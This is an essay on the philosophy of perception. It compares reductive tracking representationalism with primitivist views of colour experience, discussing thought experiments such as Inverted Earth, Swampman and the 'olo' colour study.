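# Reductive tracking representationalism versus primitivist and consciousness-first representationalism

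## What representationalists agree on and where they divide

Representationalism is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what sensory experience is. Its defenders hold that to see a colour, smell an orange or feel a pain is to represent the world, or one's own body, as being a certain way, somewhat as believing is. The theory took much of its present form in the 1990s in the work of Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan, physicalists who wanted to use it to explain consciousness as something physical. If experience is a kind of representation, and representation consists of physical links between a brain and its surroundings, then consciousness consists of physical links too. Other representationalists accept that experience is representation but deny that anyone can complete this reduction. The two sides disagree about what qualities such as redness or the smell of citrus are,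 and about how a brain could make anyone aware of them.

### The hallucinated tomato

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid visual hallucinations. In *How Does Color Experience Represent the World?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz imagines a woman with the condition who hallucinates a tomato. Something reddish and round seems to be in front of her, but nothing in the room or in her brain has that colour and shape. Yet a description of her experience that left out redness and roundness would leave out most of what it is like. How, then, are redness and roundness involved in her experience?

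Before representationalism caught on, the dominant view was that someone hallucinating a tomato is aware of a mental image, a "sense datum", which really is red and round. Its defenders extended this to ordinary sight, so that even someone looking at a real tomato is directly aware only of an image. The view requires a non-physical object, since no physical object near the hallucinator is red and round. Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, adds two difficulties. In a faint, dreamlike hallucination of a tiger, the tiger may not appear to have any particular number of stripes, but an image of a tiger would have to have one. In the waterfall illusion, after a long look at falling water, a stationary rock seems to drift upwards and stay put at the same time, and no image could do both.

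Representationalists explain the woman's experience without the image. She is in a state that falsely represents something red and round as being in front of her. False beliefs work the same way. Someone who believes that there is a red ball in the next room attributes redness and roundness to something, even if the room is empty. The tiger and the rock are no longer puzzling either, because a description can be vague or contradict itself without there being a vague or contradictory object that it describes.

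Representationalists also hold that seeing a real tomato is the same kind of state as hallucinating one, but with a true content. Naive realists disagree. They hold that the tomato itself is part of what ordinary seeing consists in, and many add that a hallucination is merely a state that the subject cannot tell apart from seeing. Pautz replies that hallucinating a very unusual shape gives the subject a new ability to think about exactly that shape, and that her inability to tell the hallucination apart from seeing does not adequately explain that ability. The reply seems right against purely negative accounts of hallucination, but it does not rule out a mixed view on which hallucinations represent and accurate seeing does not. Reductive and nonreductive representationalists still assume that hallucination and seeing share a common account, and they disagree about further questions.

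### What the theory says exactly

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for a subject to have it. The content of an experience is the way it represents things as being. In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) say that a proposition is part of the content of a visual experience if and only if it visually appears to the subject that the proposition is true. If a proposition in the content is false, the experience is to that extent an illusion.

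A sensible property is a quality that experience presents things as having, such as redness, a pitch or a minty smell. The term is neutral about the nature of the quality. Pautz writes "sensible redness" to stay neutral, because philosophers disagree even over whether the English word "red" names that quality. The woman's experience represents redness but is not itself red, any more than the word "red" is.

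That leaves the representation relation, the relation between a subject and a sensible property in virtue of which the property seems present, even in hallucination. "Represents" is a term of art here, and Pautz complains that representationalists have rarely explained it. The remedy is to define the relation by its work. Representationalism becomes the claim that there is exactly one relation R such that:

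- having an experience with a certain phenomenal character consists in bearing R to a certain array of properties;
- a thinker who bears R to a property can thereby form beliefs about it and know what it is like;
- a subject can bear R to a property that nothing in the vicinity has.

In logical notation, to hallucinate the tomato is to bear R to λx(x is red and x is round and x is before me), the complex property of being red, round and in front of the subject. The definition leaves open what R is.

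A state can represent redness without being an experience of it. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, compare seeing pure red with thinking about it, having a standing belief about it and registering it unconsciously in early visual processing. All four states arguably represent the same quality, but only the first has the character of seeing red. Most representationalists therefore add a role condition, a further requirement that a representation with the right content must meet to be conscious. Dretske and Tye require, roughly, that the state be available to inform thought and action. Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, considers requiring instead that the subject represent the content in a phenomenal manner. This secures the link between content and character, but it relies on the notion of consciousness, so a physicalist who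 wants a reduction must still explain the phenomenal manner in other terms.

### Two questions

Anyone who accepts all this still has to explain what sensible properties are and what makes a state represent them. Pautz pairs these questions and holds that every representationalist must answer both.

A reductive answer is an identity claim, like "water is H2O". It equates something with a construction from basic physical properties, using general notions such as causation and similarity. A reductive account of sensible properties might equate redness with a way of reflecting light. A reductive account of the representation relation equates representing with tracking. An internal state tracks a property if it responds to that property under specified conditions, or has the function of doing so, roughly as the state of a thermometer indicates a temperature. On this view, the woman's brain state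 represents red because red things normally cause it, even though none did on this occasion. Reductive tracking representationalism is reductive about both sensible properties and the representation relation.

Nonreductive representationalists deny that any such identity exists. Primitivists about sensible properties think that redness is a simple quality, not identical to any physical, dispositional or mental property. Primitivists about the representation relation think that the relation by which we experience such qualities is not identical to any physical or functional relation. Neither view amounts to dualism by itself, since physical facts might still determine every fact about experience without being identical to those facts.

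### Reflectance, metamers and the structure of the hues

If redness is a physical property, Byrne and Hilbert think it should meet three conditions. It should belong to surfaces, because surfaces look coloured. It should stay the same when the lighting changes, because a tomato does not seem to change colour when someone carries it from sunlight into lamplight. And the visual system must be able to recover it from the eye's responses. Surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, meets all three. It is a disposition, so a tomato keeps its reflectance inside a closed refrigerator. For lamps and coloured glass, Byrne and Hilbert widen the notion to include light that an object emits or transmits.

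There is a complication, and it comes from the eye. Human colour vision relies on three types of cone cell, each sensitive to a broad band of wavelengths. In a simple model, the response of cone type i to a surface is

Σ I(λ) · R(λ) · sᵢ(λ), summed over the wavelengths λ,

where I is the light falling on the surface, R the reflectance and sᵢ the sensitivity of that type of cone. A reflectance is a whole curve, and the eye reduces it to three numbers. Two quite different curves can give the same three, and then the surfaces look exactly alike. Such surfaces are metamers. They match relative to a particular light, and under another light the match may fail. The same thing happens with lights themselves: about 6 watts at 540 nanometres mixed with about 25 watts at 650 affects the cones just as about 10 watts at 580 does.

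So no shade of red can be one specific reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that colours are types of reflectance, large sets of reflectance curves that look the same to us. They say they needed sets anyway, because two purple objects usually differ in reflectance even when nobody has contrived a match. They concede that a physicist would find the sets a jumble, but argue that a jumbled category can still be objective, since rubies would have had their reflectance type even if humans had never evolved. That seems correct, though it leaves open how a brain state comes to represent such an untidy property rather than a similar one.

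Hues are also either unique or binary. A unique hue looks unmixed. Byrne and Hilbert describe experiments in which an observer adjusts a narrow-band light until it looks yellow and not at all reddish or greenish. Red, green and blue have unmixed versions too. Orange is binary because every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Purple, olive and turquoise are also binary. Mixture here refers to how a colour looks, whatever pigments produce it. A painter can make green out of blue and yellow, but there is a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Strictly, as *Unique Hues* points out, a unique hue is a class of colours: unique red includes the reddish greys, browns and pinks with no blue or yellow in them. Nothing obvious in the reflectance of an orange surface marks the colour as a mixture, and a theorist who identifies colours with reflectances has to account for that.

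### Who holds what

The two questions are independent of each other, so there are four combinations.

| | The relation is reducible | The relation is primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible properties are reducible | Dretske, Tye, Lycan; Byrne and Hilbert, with a reservation | Ned Block comes close |
| Sensible properties are primitive | Open to a tracking theorist | Chalmers, Pautz; perhaps Colin McGinn |

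Byrne and Hilbert defend the physical account of colour but find none of the existing naturalistic theories of representation convincing. They belong in their cell only if "tracking" is used loosely, as Pautz uses it, for whatever physical relation to reflectances turns out to make experiences represent colour. McGinn holds that colours are simple qualities, and Pautz proposes on his behalf that the representation relation is also irreducible. The table also does not show whether each philosopher thinks tomatoes are really red. McGinn thinks that objects do have the simple colours they normally appear to have. Chalmers, who calls these qualities "perfect" colours, and Pautz think that nothing has them.

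The two mixed cells are substantive positions. Tracking does not require the tracked property to be physical. If tomatoes had a simple redness in addition to their reflectance, a brain state might respond to it or covary with it. Bourget and Mendelovici warn that a tracking theorist who wants to be a physicalist should not adopt this view, since it puts non-physical qualities into the world. Reflectance also already seems to explain why the tomato affects our eyes as it does, so it is hard to see what causal role the simple redness would have.

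Conversely, an irreducible relation can have ordinary properties as its objects. Pautz, for example, thinks that we bear such a relation to roundness. He reports that Block also accepts an irreducible relation of this kind and has suggested that the bluish quality we experience is a neural property of our own brains.

### Does consciousness come first?

Philosophers who hold the two primitivist claims often also hold that consciousness is more fundamental than other forms of intentionality. Intentionality is the "aboutness" of mental states, as when a belief is about Paris or a fear is about spiders. Chalmers distinguishes philosophers who ground consciousness in intentionality from those who ground intentionality in consciousness. He sympathises more with the second group, while accepting a form of representationalism.

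Pautz (2008), in *The Interdependence of Phenomenology and Intentionality*, shows how these claims are independent. If having an experience is the same thing as bearing R to a content, then experience cannot explain that intentionality, because nothing explains itself. But experience might still explain all other intentionality, including what we believe and desire. Pautz calls this view "restricted prioritism" and points out that even a reductionist could accept it. On the reductionist's version, physical relations to the environment would settle what a subject experiences, and those experiences would settle what the subject believes. Conversely, someone could think that the representation relation is primitive and that beliefs get their content from tracking rather than from experience.

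Reductionists such as Dretske and Tye explain consciousness partly by its readiness to inform thought and reasoning, so they cannot also explain thought by consciousness without arguing in a circle. To avoid this, they would need a role condition that does not presuppose thought. A full consciousness-first view goes further than restricted prioritism by adding that no prior, non-conscious kind of representation explains experience, which excludes a reduction to tracking.

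### Inside or outside the head

Phenomenal externalism is the view that phenomenal character depends at least partly on the subject's environment or history, and phenomenal internalism is the view that it does not. Externalists, unlike internalists, allow that two subjects who are physically identical from the skin inwards might have different experiences. Pautz gives the extreme example of a brain that happens to match yours but has always floated in empty space. On the standard tracking theories, this brain experiences no colours, because its states have never had the right connection to coloured things. According to internalists, it could be having the tomato hallucination.

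Tracking theorists are mostly externalists, and primitivists about the relation are mostly internalists, but neither pairing is logically required. Bourget and Mendelovici mention Frank Jackson, who combines representationalism with something like a tracking theory on which physical duplicates always stand in the same relations to their surroundings. And an irreducible relation might still depend on the environment. Even if experience is a relation to redness, it doesn't follow that anything outside the head helps determine it. Pautz holds that experience can be both relational and internally determined. On his view, the woman's brain alone might be enough to relate her to a quality that no tomato has.

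## Two accounts of tracking: covariation under optimal conditions and biological function

Tracking theorists deny that the hallucinating woman's brain alone could relate her to redness. They reduce consciousness to representation that meets a role condition, and then reduce representation to tracking.

### Why go by way of representation

It is hard to see why any brain activity should feel like anything. Representation seems easier to explain, because many leading theories of it already appeal to physical links with the environment.

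Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, explains the appeal of the reduction before attacking it. A dualist needs special laws to connect brain states with experiences, which make the theory of the world more complicated. A reductionist, who identifies experiences with something physical, needs no such laws. Pautz uses David Lewis's example of a grid of pixels, each light or dark. If the pixels form a face, no further law is needed to produce it, because the face just is the pattern of pixels. On the reductive view, experiences are related to the physical facts in roughly the same way.

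The reduction also treats colour and shape alike. Most philosophers think that there are round things outside us and that we represent roundness because round things normally cause certain states in us. A tomato's redness seems to fill the same region as its roundness, and we seem to be aware of both in the same way. If tracking explains our awareness of roundness, it should explain our awareness of redness too. Since the visual system tracks reflectances, this account of representation implies that colours, including redness, are types of reflectance.

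Bourget and Mendelovici think the best motivation for tracking representationalism is the mapping problem, the problem of saying which physical states go with which experiences. Someone could be certain that consciousness is physical and still have no idea whether a comatose patient feels pain, or whether there is anything it is like to be an ant. Tracking representationalism offers a recipe for answering such questions. We identify the states that meet the role condition and find out what each of them tracks, and from that we know what each is like. Bourget and Mendelovici argue that every existing theory that comes close to providing a recipe has this form, including theories from neuroscientists such as Francis Crick. They doubt that the recipe gives the right answers. Applying it also requires an account of what tracking is.

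### Two definitions

A theory of tracking has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state. The simplest proposal, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not do this and so makes misrepresentation impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, it represents something like "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. The same would be true of every apparent error, because its cause would become part of the content.

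Michael Tye does this by considering how the state would behave if all went well. On his definition, a state S of a creature c represents that P if and only if, were optimal conditions to obtain,

- S would occur in c if and only if P, and
- S would occur in c because P.

In good light and at close range, foxes would not put Joan in the state that cats cause in her, so the state represents cats. The account also requires that the presence of a cat explain the state, because two things can reliably occur together without either explaining the other.

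According to Fred Dretske, a state represents F if and only if it has the function of indicating F. A state of type R indicates that C obtains only if C does obtain and, given the background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is one, so nothing can indicate falsely. A state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating something but does not indicate it, just as a damaged pineal gland can fail to secrete melatonin while still having the function of secreting it.

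Functions of this kind come from history. On the definition that the encyclopedia quotes from the philosopher Karen Neander, the function of a trait is, roughly, whatever such traits did for an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. Other histories, such as learning, may also confer functions, but Dretske relies on evolution for sensory experience. Pautz writes the resulting account of the representation relation as

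λxλy(x is in an internal state that is poised for cognitive access and has the systemic biological function of tracking y).

"Poised for cognitive access" is the role condition, and "systemic" means that the function belongs to the innate sensory system.

William Lycan favours a broadly evolutionary version of the tracking theory, without committing himself to any one version. Unlike Dretske and Tye, he thinks content fixes phenomenal character only within a single sense, because each sense has its own manner of representing, which he identifies with some functional role. Seeing that a coin is round and feeling that it is round could then have the same content but differ in what they are like.

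Suppose a fruit-eating primate has a state R in its visual cortex that occurs when a ripe red fruit is in view. On Tye's definition, R represents what it would occur with in good light and with healthy eyes. That would be red surfaces rather than ripe fruit, since red leaves would also produce R and ripe green figs would not. If an odd light makes an unripe fruit produce R, the animal misperceives it as red. On Dretske's definition, R represents what it evolved to indicate. This is less obvious, because R presumably spread by helping the animal's ancestors to eat, so it could represent fruit, nutritious things, or just the red roundish things that tend to be nutritious. Ken Aizawa raises this problem with a similar example in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero's blog post about naturalistic theories of content. Dretske's strict notion of indication helps somewhat. If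 red leaves always produced R too, R never made the presence of fruit certain, so redness is the better candidate.

So the two definitions can agree about an ordinary animal, whose senses work best in the sort of conditions in which they evolved. To find a case where they disagree, we need a subject whose present surroundings differ from those in its history, or one that has no history.

### A journey to Inverted Earth

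Ned Block imagined a planet just like ours except that everything has the opposite colour. Ripe tomatoes are green there, grass is red and the sky is yellow. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their green tomatoes "red". While you sleep, someone secretly takes you there and fits your optic nerve with a device that inverts colour signals. When you wake up, the two inversions cancel out. A green tomato puts you into R, the state that red tomatoes used to produce, and you call the tomato "red", as your neighbours do. You might live there for the rest of your life without noticing anything odd.

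At first R presumably still represents red, and you are wrong about the colour of tomatoes. But green surfaces keep causing R for years, long after your brain has adjusted to the device. A theory on which R's content depends on how R now covaries with the environment seems to imply that R comes to represent green. Representationalism then implies that your experience of tomatoes becomes an experience of green. Block finds this incredible, because nothing has changed in your brain and nothing seems to you to have changed.

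A covariation theorist could accept that the experience changes, and that your memory of what tomatoes used to look like changes with it. Tye himself saw a further difficulty, which *Inverted earth* (2009) sets out. Your experience of the sky has to change from blue to yellow, either abruptly or gradually. An abrupt switch would be hard to miss, and no particular day seems the right one for it. A gradual change would presumably pass through the greens, so you would have greenish experiences of the sky for a while, even though the state never came to track green. What the experience was like would then no longer match what it represented, and representationalism would be false.

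Dretske's account avoids these consequences. R evolved on Earth to indicate red, and a device in your optic nerve does not change your ancestry, so you still experience red and are still wrong about the color of tomatoes. This seems to me the natural verdict, but it depends on how far back the relevant history goes. Biological functions can lapse, as the function of flight has in penguins' flippers, and some philosophers therefore tie functions to recent selection. On their version, if a lineage with built-in inverters lived on Inverted Earth for long enough, R would acquire the function of indicating green. That is easier to accept than Block's result, because no individual's experience would have to change.

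### The man from the swamp

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to assemble into an exact duplicate of you. Donald Davidson introduced this creature, Swampman, in 1987. When shown a ripe tomato, he goes into R, reaches for the tomato and praises its colour. It seems plausible that he sees red as you do.

On Dretske's theory, Swampman has no experiences. He has no ancestors, so natural selection has given his states no functions, and they therefore represent nothing. On a covariation theory, he can experience red if optimal conditions do not depend on history, since under those conditions state R would occur in him if and only if, and because, a red surface was in front of him.

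Swampman's behaviour raises a related worry. His arm moves towards the tomato exactly as yours does, and from the same internal causes. If your experience consists partly in your evolutionary history, it is hard to see how it could help to move your arm. Bourget and Mendelovici press this objection against every theory on which experience depends on things outside the body, including Tye's. Dretske concedes that experiences do not directly cause movements, but thinks they explain other things. For example, the fact that R has the function of indicating red might explain why R tends to occur when red things are around. Bourget and Mendelovici reject the concession because it seems obvious that seeing the tomato is part of what makes you reach for it.

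Function theorists can accommodate Swampman in several ways. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) allows Swampman's states to acquire content soon after he appears, since he requires only that content depend on structures that persist for the right sort of causal reason, one that confers a function. Swampman would still see nothing when he first opened his eyes.

Another reply is that Swampman is a fiction, whereas teleological theories describe the real nature of representation, and our intuitions have no special authority about that. People could recognise water, after all, long before they knew what it was. The reply is strongest when the theory is about a scientific kind, and *What really lives in the swamp* discusses work that uses teleology to explain the role of representation in cognitive science. The reply is weaker for consciousness, because if having an experience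 is identical to being in a state with a certain function, nothing could have one without the other, and so even a merely possible creature is a fair test of the theory.

A function theorist can still insist that the theory's prediction about the test is correct. Pautz thinks such theories are false but agrees that intuition alone cannot refute them. Euclid and Ptolemy held that rays leave the eyes and that we see whatever the rays fall on. On that view too, two people with identical bodies could have different experiences if their rays hit different things. Their theory was wrong but not absurd, and evidence refuted it.

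### What makes conditions optimal?

The word "optimal" in Tye's definition can be explained in several ways, and the definition has different implications for state R under each.

| Optimal conditions are those | The traveller, after many years on Inverted Earth | Swampman, on first seeing a tomato |
|---|---|---|
| in which nothing interferes with the state | Sees red if the inverter counts as interference, green if not | Sees red |
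| in which natural selection favoured the state | Sees red | Sees nothing |
| that have prevailed for most of the state's history | Sees green eventually, if the history is the traveller's own | Sees nothing yet |

If selection fixes the optimal conditions, Tye's theory handles Inverted Earth but fails on Swampman, just as Dretske's does, so the two definitions hardly differ. If optimal conditions are simply those without interference, Swampman can see, but a defender of the theory has to explain why the inverter interferes and the lens of the eye does not. Only a theorist who appeals to evolution can answer that the lens is part of the eye's design.

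Block raised a problem for accounts that use evolution for creatures that evolved and something else for creatures that did not. He imagined sending Swampman to Inverted Earth with the inverter in place. Swampman has no evolutionary history to keep his experience the same, so the puzzle about the traveller returns. Tye discussed the two thought experiments together in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism* (1998), and in a book two years later he looked for an account of optimal conditions that would apply equally to a normal human and to the human's swamp duplicate. For such an account to succeed, the inverter must count as a disturbance even in a creature that nothing designed.

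Bourget and Mendelovici call the result "implausibly ad hoc". They make the charge only in a footnote, but a second case may explain it. Another swamp creature could come into existence with the inverter already in its optic nerve. The theorist must then decide whether the device is part of the creature's visual system or a disturbance in it. If it is a part, two creatures with the same brain and the same inverter, in front of the same tomato, have different experiences because one of them spent its first ten minutes without the device. If it is a disturbance, we need a reason that does not depend on the fact that other creatures, on another planet, lack one. A theorist could choose either answer, but I see no principled reason for the choice, apart from wanting the thought experiments to give the desired results.

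Theorists also disagree about what it is for a state to respond to a property. The state may covary with the property, either causally or merely as a pattern across possible situations, or it may indicate the property in Dretske's strict sense. Some would say that the state responds to red only if the creature perceives red, though a reductionist would then need a physical account of perceiving. Others appeal to the behaviour the state produces rather than to its causes.

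### Looking at what a state is used for

The last idea has its own tradition. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates it with monkeys that have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, look up when they hear an eagle call, and look down when they hear a snake call. In Ruth Millikan's terms, which Papineau adopts, the monkey that calls is the producer of the signal and the monkey that hears it is the consumer. The consumer's behaviour determines the content, because a call is true exactly when that behaviour would help the consumer survive. Running up a tree helps if a leopard is nearby, so the leopard call means that a leopard is nearby, even if a nervous caller raises many false alarms.

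The same analysis applies inside a single brain, where one system produces a state and others use it. Our primate uses R to reach for the fruit and eat it, which helps the animal survive if the fruit is nourishing. So R would seem to represent food.

That is a poor account of colour experience, though it may be a good account of the information the animal's eating system needs. The monkey's experience presents redness. We can also see thousands of shades without behaving differently in response to most of them. The blog post *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* reports a similar objection from Pautz, that theories based on behaviour cannot deliver contents as fine-grained as those of experience, but it defends such theories. It distinguishes naturalistic theories of content based on a state's causes, on the behaviour it leads to, or on both, and objects that another of Pautz's arguments,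 about perceivers with different nervous systems, applies only to theories based on causes alone. That objection is fair as far as it goes. A theory that combined causes and uses might let causes pick out the range of colours and uses pick out something else, but someone would still have to state it in enough detail to explain why R represents red and not food.

### A child with two histories

Function theories handle Inverted Earth by appealing to ancestry. David Chalmers argued that, on a tracking theory, someone who moved between planets would have experiences with no definite character. Lycan likewise appealed to evolutionary function in reply. Pautz then devised a case in which appealing to ancestry yields two answers.

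Harry is an ordinary human. When he looks at the blue sky, he goes into brain state B, which in his species has the function of tracking blue. Sally belongs to a species that evolved separately on another planet but is almost exactly like ours. The sky there is yellow, but a giant lens between the sky and the ground changes its light into the kind that blue things send to our eyes. So Sally's people also go into B when they look up, and in them B has the function of tracking yellow. On the function theory, Harry's experience of the sky is bluish and Sally's is yellowish, though their brains are in the same state.

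Global warming drives both species to a third planet, Middle Earth, where nothing is blue or gives off blue light. Harry and Sally meet there and have a child, since their species can interbreed. One day the child's brain spontaneously goes into B, and she vividly hallucinates a colour. Which colour does she hallucinate?

State B has the function of tracking blue in her father's line and yellow in her mother's. She has never been in B before, so nothing in her own life settles which function it has in her. If function fixes content and content fixes phenomenal character, there seems to be no fact about whether her hallucination is bluish or yellowish, and so nothing for her to discover by attending to it.

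Pautz thinks this is incoherent. He argues that if someone is having a vivid colour experience, it must be determinate whether it is an experience of blue or of yellow, even if it may be indeterminate whether a frog's brain state represents food or a small black dot, and perhaps also exactly when a baby's experiences begin. He adds that denying that colours are reflectances would not help, because one could construct the same kind of case with a state that tracked roundness in one parent's species and ovalness in the other's.

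A function theorist might simply say that what counts is the function a state has in the mother's population, so the child sees yellow. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, calls this the "arbitrary identities" option. Indefinitely many physical relations hold between the child and the two colours, and some of them would make yellow the colour represented. A theorist can consistently identify one of these with the representation relation, but it is hard to believe that the mother's population counts rather than the father's for no further reason.

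Others might accept the indeterminacy. Pautz reports a suggestion from the philosopher Cian Dorr that nothing strange remains once we have described the physical facts about the child, such as that B once tracked blue in some people and yellow in others. Pautz replies that the strange claim about her experience would still be true. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism*, offer some support for accepting the indeterminacy by arguing that the word "conscious" is semantically indeterminate. But their argument concerns what counts as consciousness at all. I think most people would find it much harder to accept the further claim that a definitely conscious experience has no definite colour.

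A covariation theorist can also reply that B represents whatever would cause it in the child as she is now, with nothing in the way. Middle Earth has no lens in its sky, so a blue object brought there and lit normally would put her into B. On this account, B represents blue and her hallucination is bluish. The 2021 version of the case makes this reply harder, because the child, now a boy called Karl, has a complete visual cortex but no eyes. The theorist would have to ask what would cause B if Karl had eyes, and then defend the claim that having eyes is part of his optimal conditions. The obvious defence is that his ancestors had eyes, but this appeals to the history that the reply was supposed to avoid. A theorist who gives the covariation reply must also deal with Inverted Earth again, without appealing to evolution.

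Finally, tracking theorists can say that it is too early to expect a definition that works in every case. Lycan has become pessimistic about finding one. In a comment on Gualtiero's post, Pautz quotes him as writing that reductive theories of content are in "terrible shape and not getting better", and reports that Lycan considers their failure the best argument for dualism. Pautz gives that failure less weight. He points out in the 2017 paper that nobody concludes that hands are irreducible just because nobody can say in basic physical terms what it is to be a hand.

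## Hallucination and qualities that nothing has

On a tracking theory, the woman who hallucinates a tomato is in R, the brain state that red surfaces normally cause. Something else has caused R this time, perhaps stray activity in her visual cortex, but R keeps its content, just as a fire alarm still signals fire when shower steam sets it off. Neither Tye's definition nor Dretske's makes R's content depend on what is in front of her now. Tracking theorists can also account for hallucinations of things nobody has ever met, such as a red tiger with scales, by letting tracking fix the content of simple representations and building complex contents out of those.

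This explanation relies on red things that exist elsewhere or existed in the past. It is less clear what to say about a simple quality that the subject has never encountered, or that no object has.

### The missing shade of blue

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, but he also offered a counterexample. He imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one and is shown the others in order, from deepest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice the gap and could supply the missing shade from his imagination.

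Suppose the man hallucinates that shade. Tye has an easy answer, because his definition concerns what would happen in optimal conditions. A surface of that shade would put the man into the state if he saw it in good light, even if no such surface has ever existed. Dretske's theory seems to require a history in which states of this type indicated the shade, and there is no such history if the man's ancestors never saw it either.

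Macpherson (2003), in *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience*, describes a reply based on Dretske's work. If someone writes "12" at one position on a clock face without numerals, every other position of the hands gains an implicit function of indicating some time. Similarly, if evolution selected a system for indicating blues, a state of that system could have the implicit function of indicating a blue that nobody has encountered. The angle of a honeybee's dance likewise indicates the direction of nectar. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, imagines that by a fluke there is never nectar in one particular direction from any hive. A dance at the corresponding angle would still represent nectar in that direction, because the general rule connecting angles with directions covers it. Some intermediate theories reach a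 similar result by matching the structure of the brain states to the structure of the colours.

William Seager argued that implicit functions have limits. He imagined a speedometer designed for speeds between 20 and 40 miles per hour. Below 20 the needle jumps about, except that it points to one particular spot when and only when the car is doing 10. The needle carries information about that speed only by accident, so it does not have the function of indicating 10 miles per hour. The missing blue falls within Seager's limits, since it lies between shades that the visual system evolved to indicate.

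### Reddish green

Macpherson's own puzzle concerns a colour outside the normal range. According to the opponent-process theory, the visual system codes hue in two channels, one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. The stronger the red signal, the weaker the green one, which would explain why some things look both reddish and yellowish but nothing ordinarily looks both reddish and greenish.

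In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported a way round this. If an eye-tracker keeps an image on the same part of the retina, the image fades and the brain fills in the area from its surroundings. In an earlier experiment, a green disc on an orange background had turned orange within seconds. Crane and Piantanida showed people a red area touching a green one and stabilised only the boundary between them, so the brain had to fill it in from two opposed colours. Some observers saw tiny red and green dots, or islands of one colour on the other. Others saw a colour new to them, which several called a reddish green, redder near the red edge and greener near the green edge. One observer, an artist with a large colour vocabulary, could not name it.

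Macpherson asks what physical property these people's experiences represented. A physicalist finds out what redness is by looking for something shared by the things that normal perceivers call red in good conditions, but nobody can collect reddish-green things to compare. Dretske cannot easily give the state a function either. Humans did not evolve to use eye-trackers, and any information the state carries seems as accidental as the speedometer's information about 10 miles per hour. Tye might say that wearing an eye-tracker is the optimal condition for seeing reddish green, as using a microscope is for seeing fine structure. Macpherson finds this ad hoc because we have a general explanation of why small things need magnification, whereas the only reason to call the eye-tracker optimal is to give this one experience content.

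A more promising reply is that the content combines several properties. In the 1990s Byrne and Hilbert proposed that an experience of orange represents two properties, reddishness and yellowishness, where reddishness is what red, orange and purple things share. An experience of reddish green might then represent both reddishness and greenishness. Macpherson objects that people saw many particular shades of reddish green, and that a thing cannot be forty per cent reddish any more than it can be forty per cent square. But in *Color realism and color science* Byrne and Hilbert let such components come in degrees, which would give each shade its own content. No surface could satisfy that content, just as no rock could satisfy the content of the waterfall illusion.

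The experiment is also open to doubt. Macpherson, writing twenty years later, knew of no replication, and there were anecdotal reports that the colour was not new. She replies that a counterexample only needs to be possible, and that a creature's brain could work in a way that lets a scientist bypass its normal processing to produce such an experience. This reply assumes too much. A scientist could certainly put a brain into a state that no object normally causes, but a tracking theorist will deny that a state without content would feel like anything new, although a measured case would be harder to dismiss.

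### Olo

If you stare at a red light and then look at a green one, the green looks more saturated than it normally can. The red light has bleached the pigment in the cones sensitive to long wavelengths, so the green light mostly affects the cones sensitive to medium wavelengths. Cone adaptation also seems to explain the hues of afterimages. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* reports experiments in which observers matched the hues of their afterimages. These hues differed from those that opponent theories predict, and the differences correlated at 0.98 with the differences that cone adaptation predicts. But colours produced by adaptation are fleeting and therefore hard to measure.

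Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, found a way to sustain such a colour. Vision scientists label the three types of cone L, M and S, for long, medium and short wavelengths. Any light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both, so in natural vision the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone. The researchers mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each subject's retina and classified them by type. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and aimed about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at individual M cones. Subjects saw a coloured square a little under one degree across, roughly twice the width of the full moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

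Five subjects, three of them authors of the paper, made 222 colour matches. The researchers called the colour of the M-cone square "olo". In the crucial comparison, subjects tried to match olo with light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours in ordinary vision. Every subject had to add white to olo to get a match, and the matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres, in the teals. Subjects rated olo's saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the near-single-wavelength light of the same hue. When the researchers aimed each pulse two cones to the side, the square took on the laser's ordinary colour.

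The sample is small, and the three subjects who were authors knew what the study was for, though not which condition they were seeing. The laser's aim was also imperfect, and the researchers estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured went into the intended ones. But stray light shifts olo towards the laser's ordinary colour, so it cannot explain why everyone had to add white to olo.

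John Barbur, a vision scientist at City St George's, University of London, told reporters that olo "is not a new colour" but a more saturated green, according to Euronews (2025). Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color* reports that Ren Ng, who co-authored the study, compares seeing olo to having only ever seen pastel pink and then seeing an intense version of it, which people call red. Barbur and Ng seem to disagree mainly about how to count colours, since both accept that olo is more saturated than any ordinary green. Representationalists can leave that question open, because on their view, if seeing olo differs in phenomenal character from seeing every ordinary teal, it must also differ in content.

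It is hard to say what physical property that content could involve. Because L or S cones respond to every wavelength that M cones respond to, a light that affected M cones alone would need negative power at some wavelengths, which is impossible. Ordinary light also cannot produce the colour that the subjects actually saw. If a state represents whatever surface or light would cause it in good conditions, olo experiences represent nothing.

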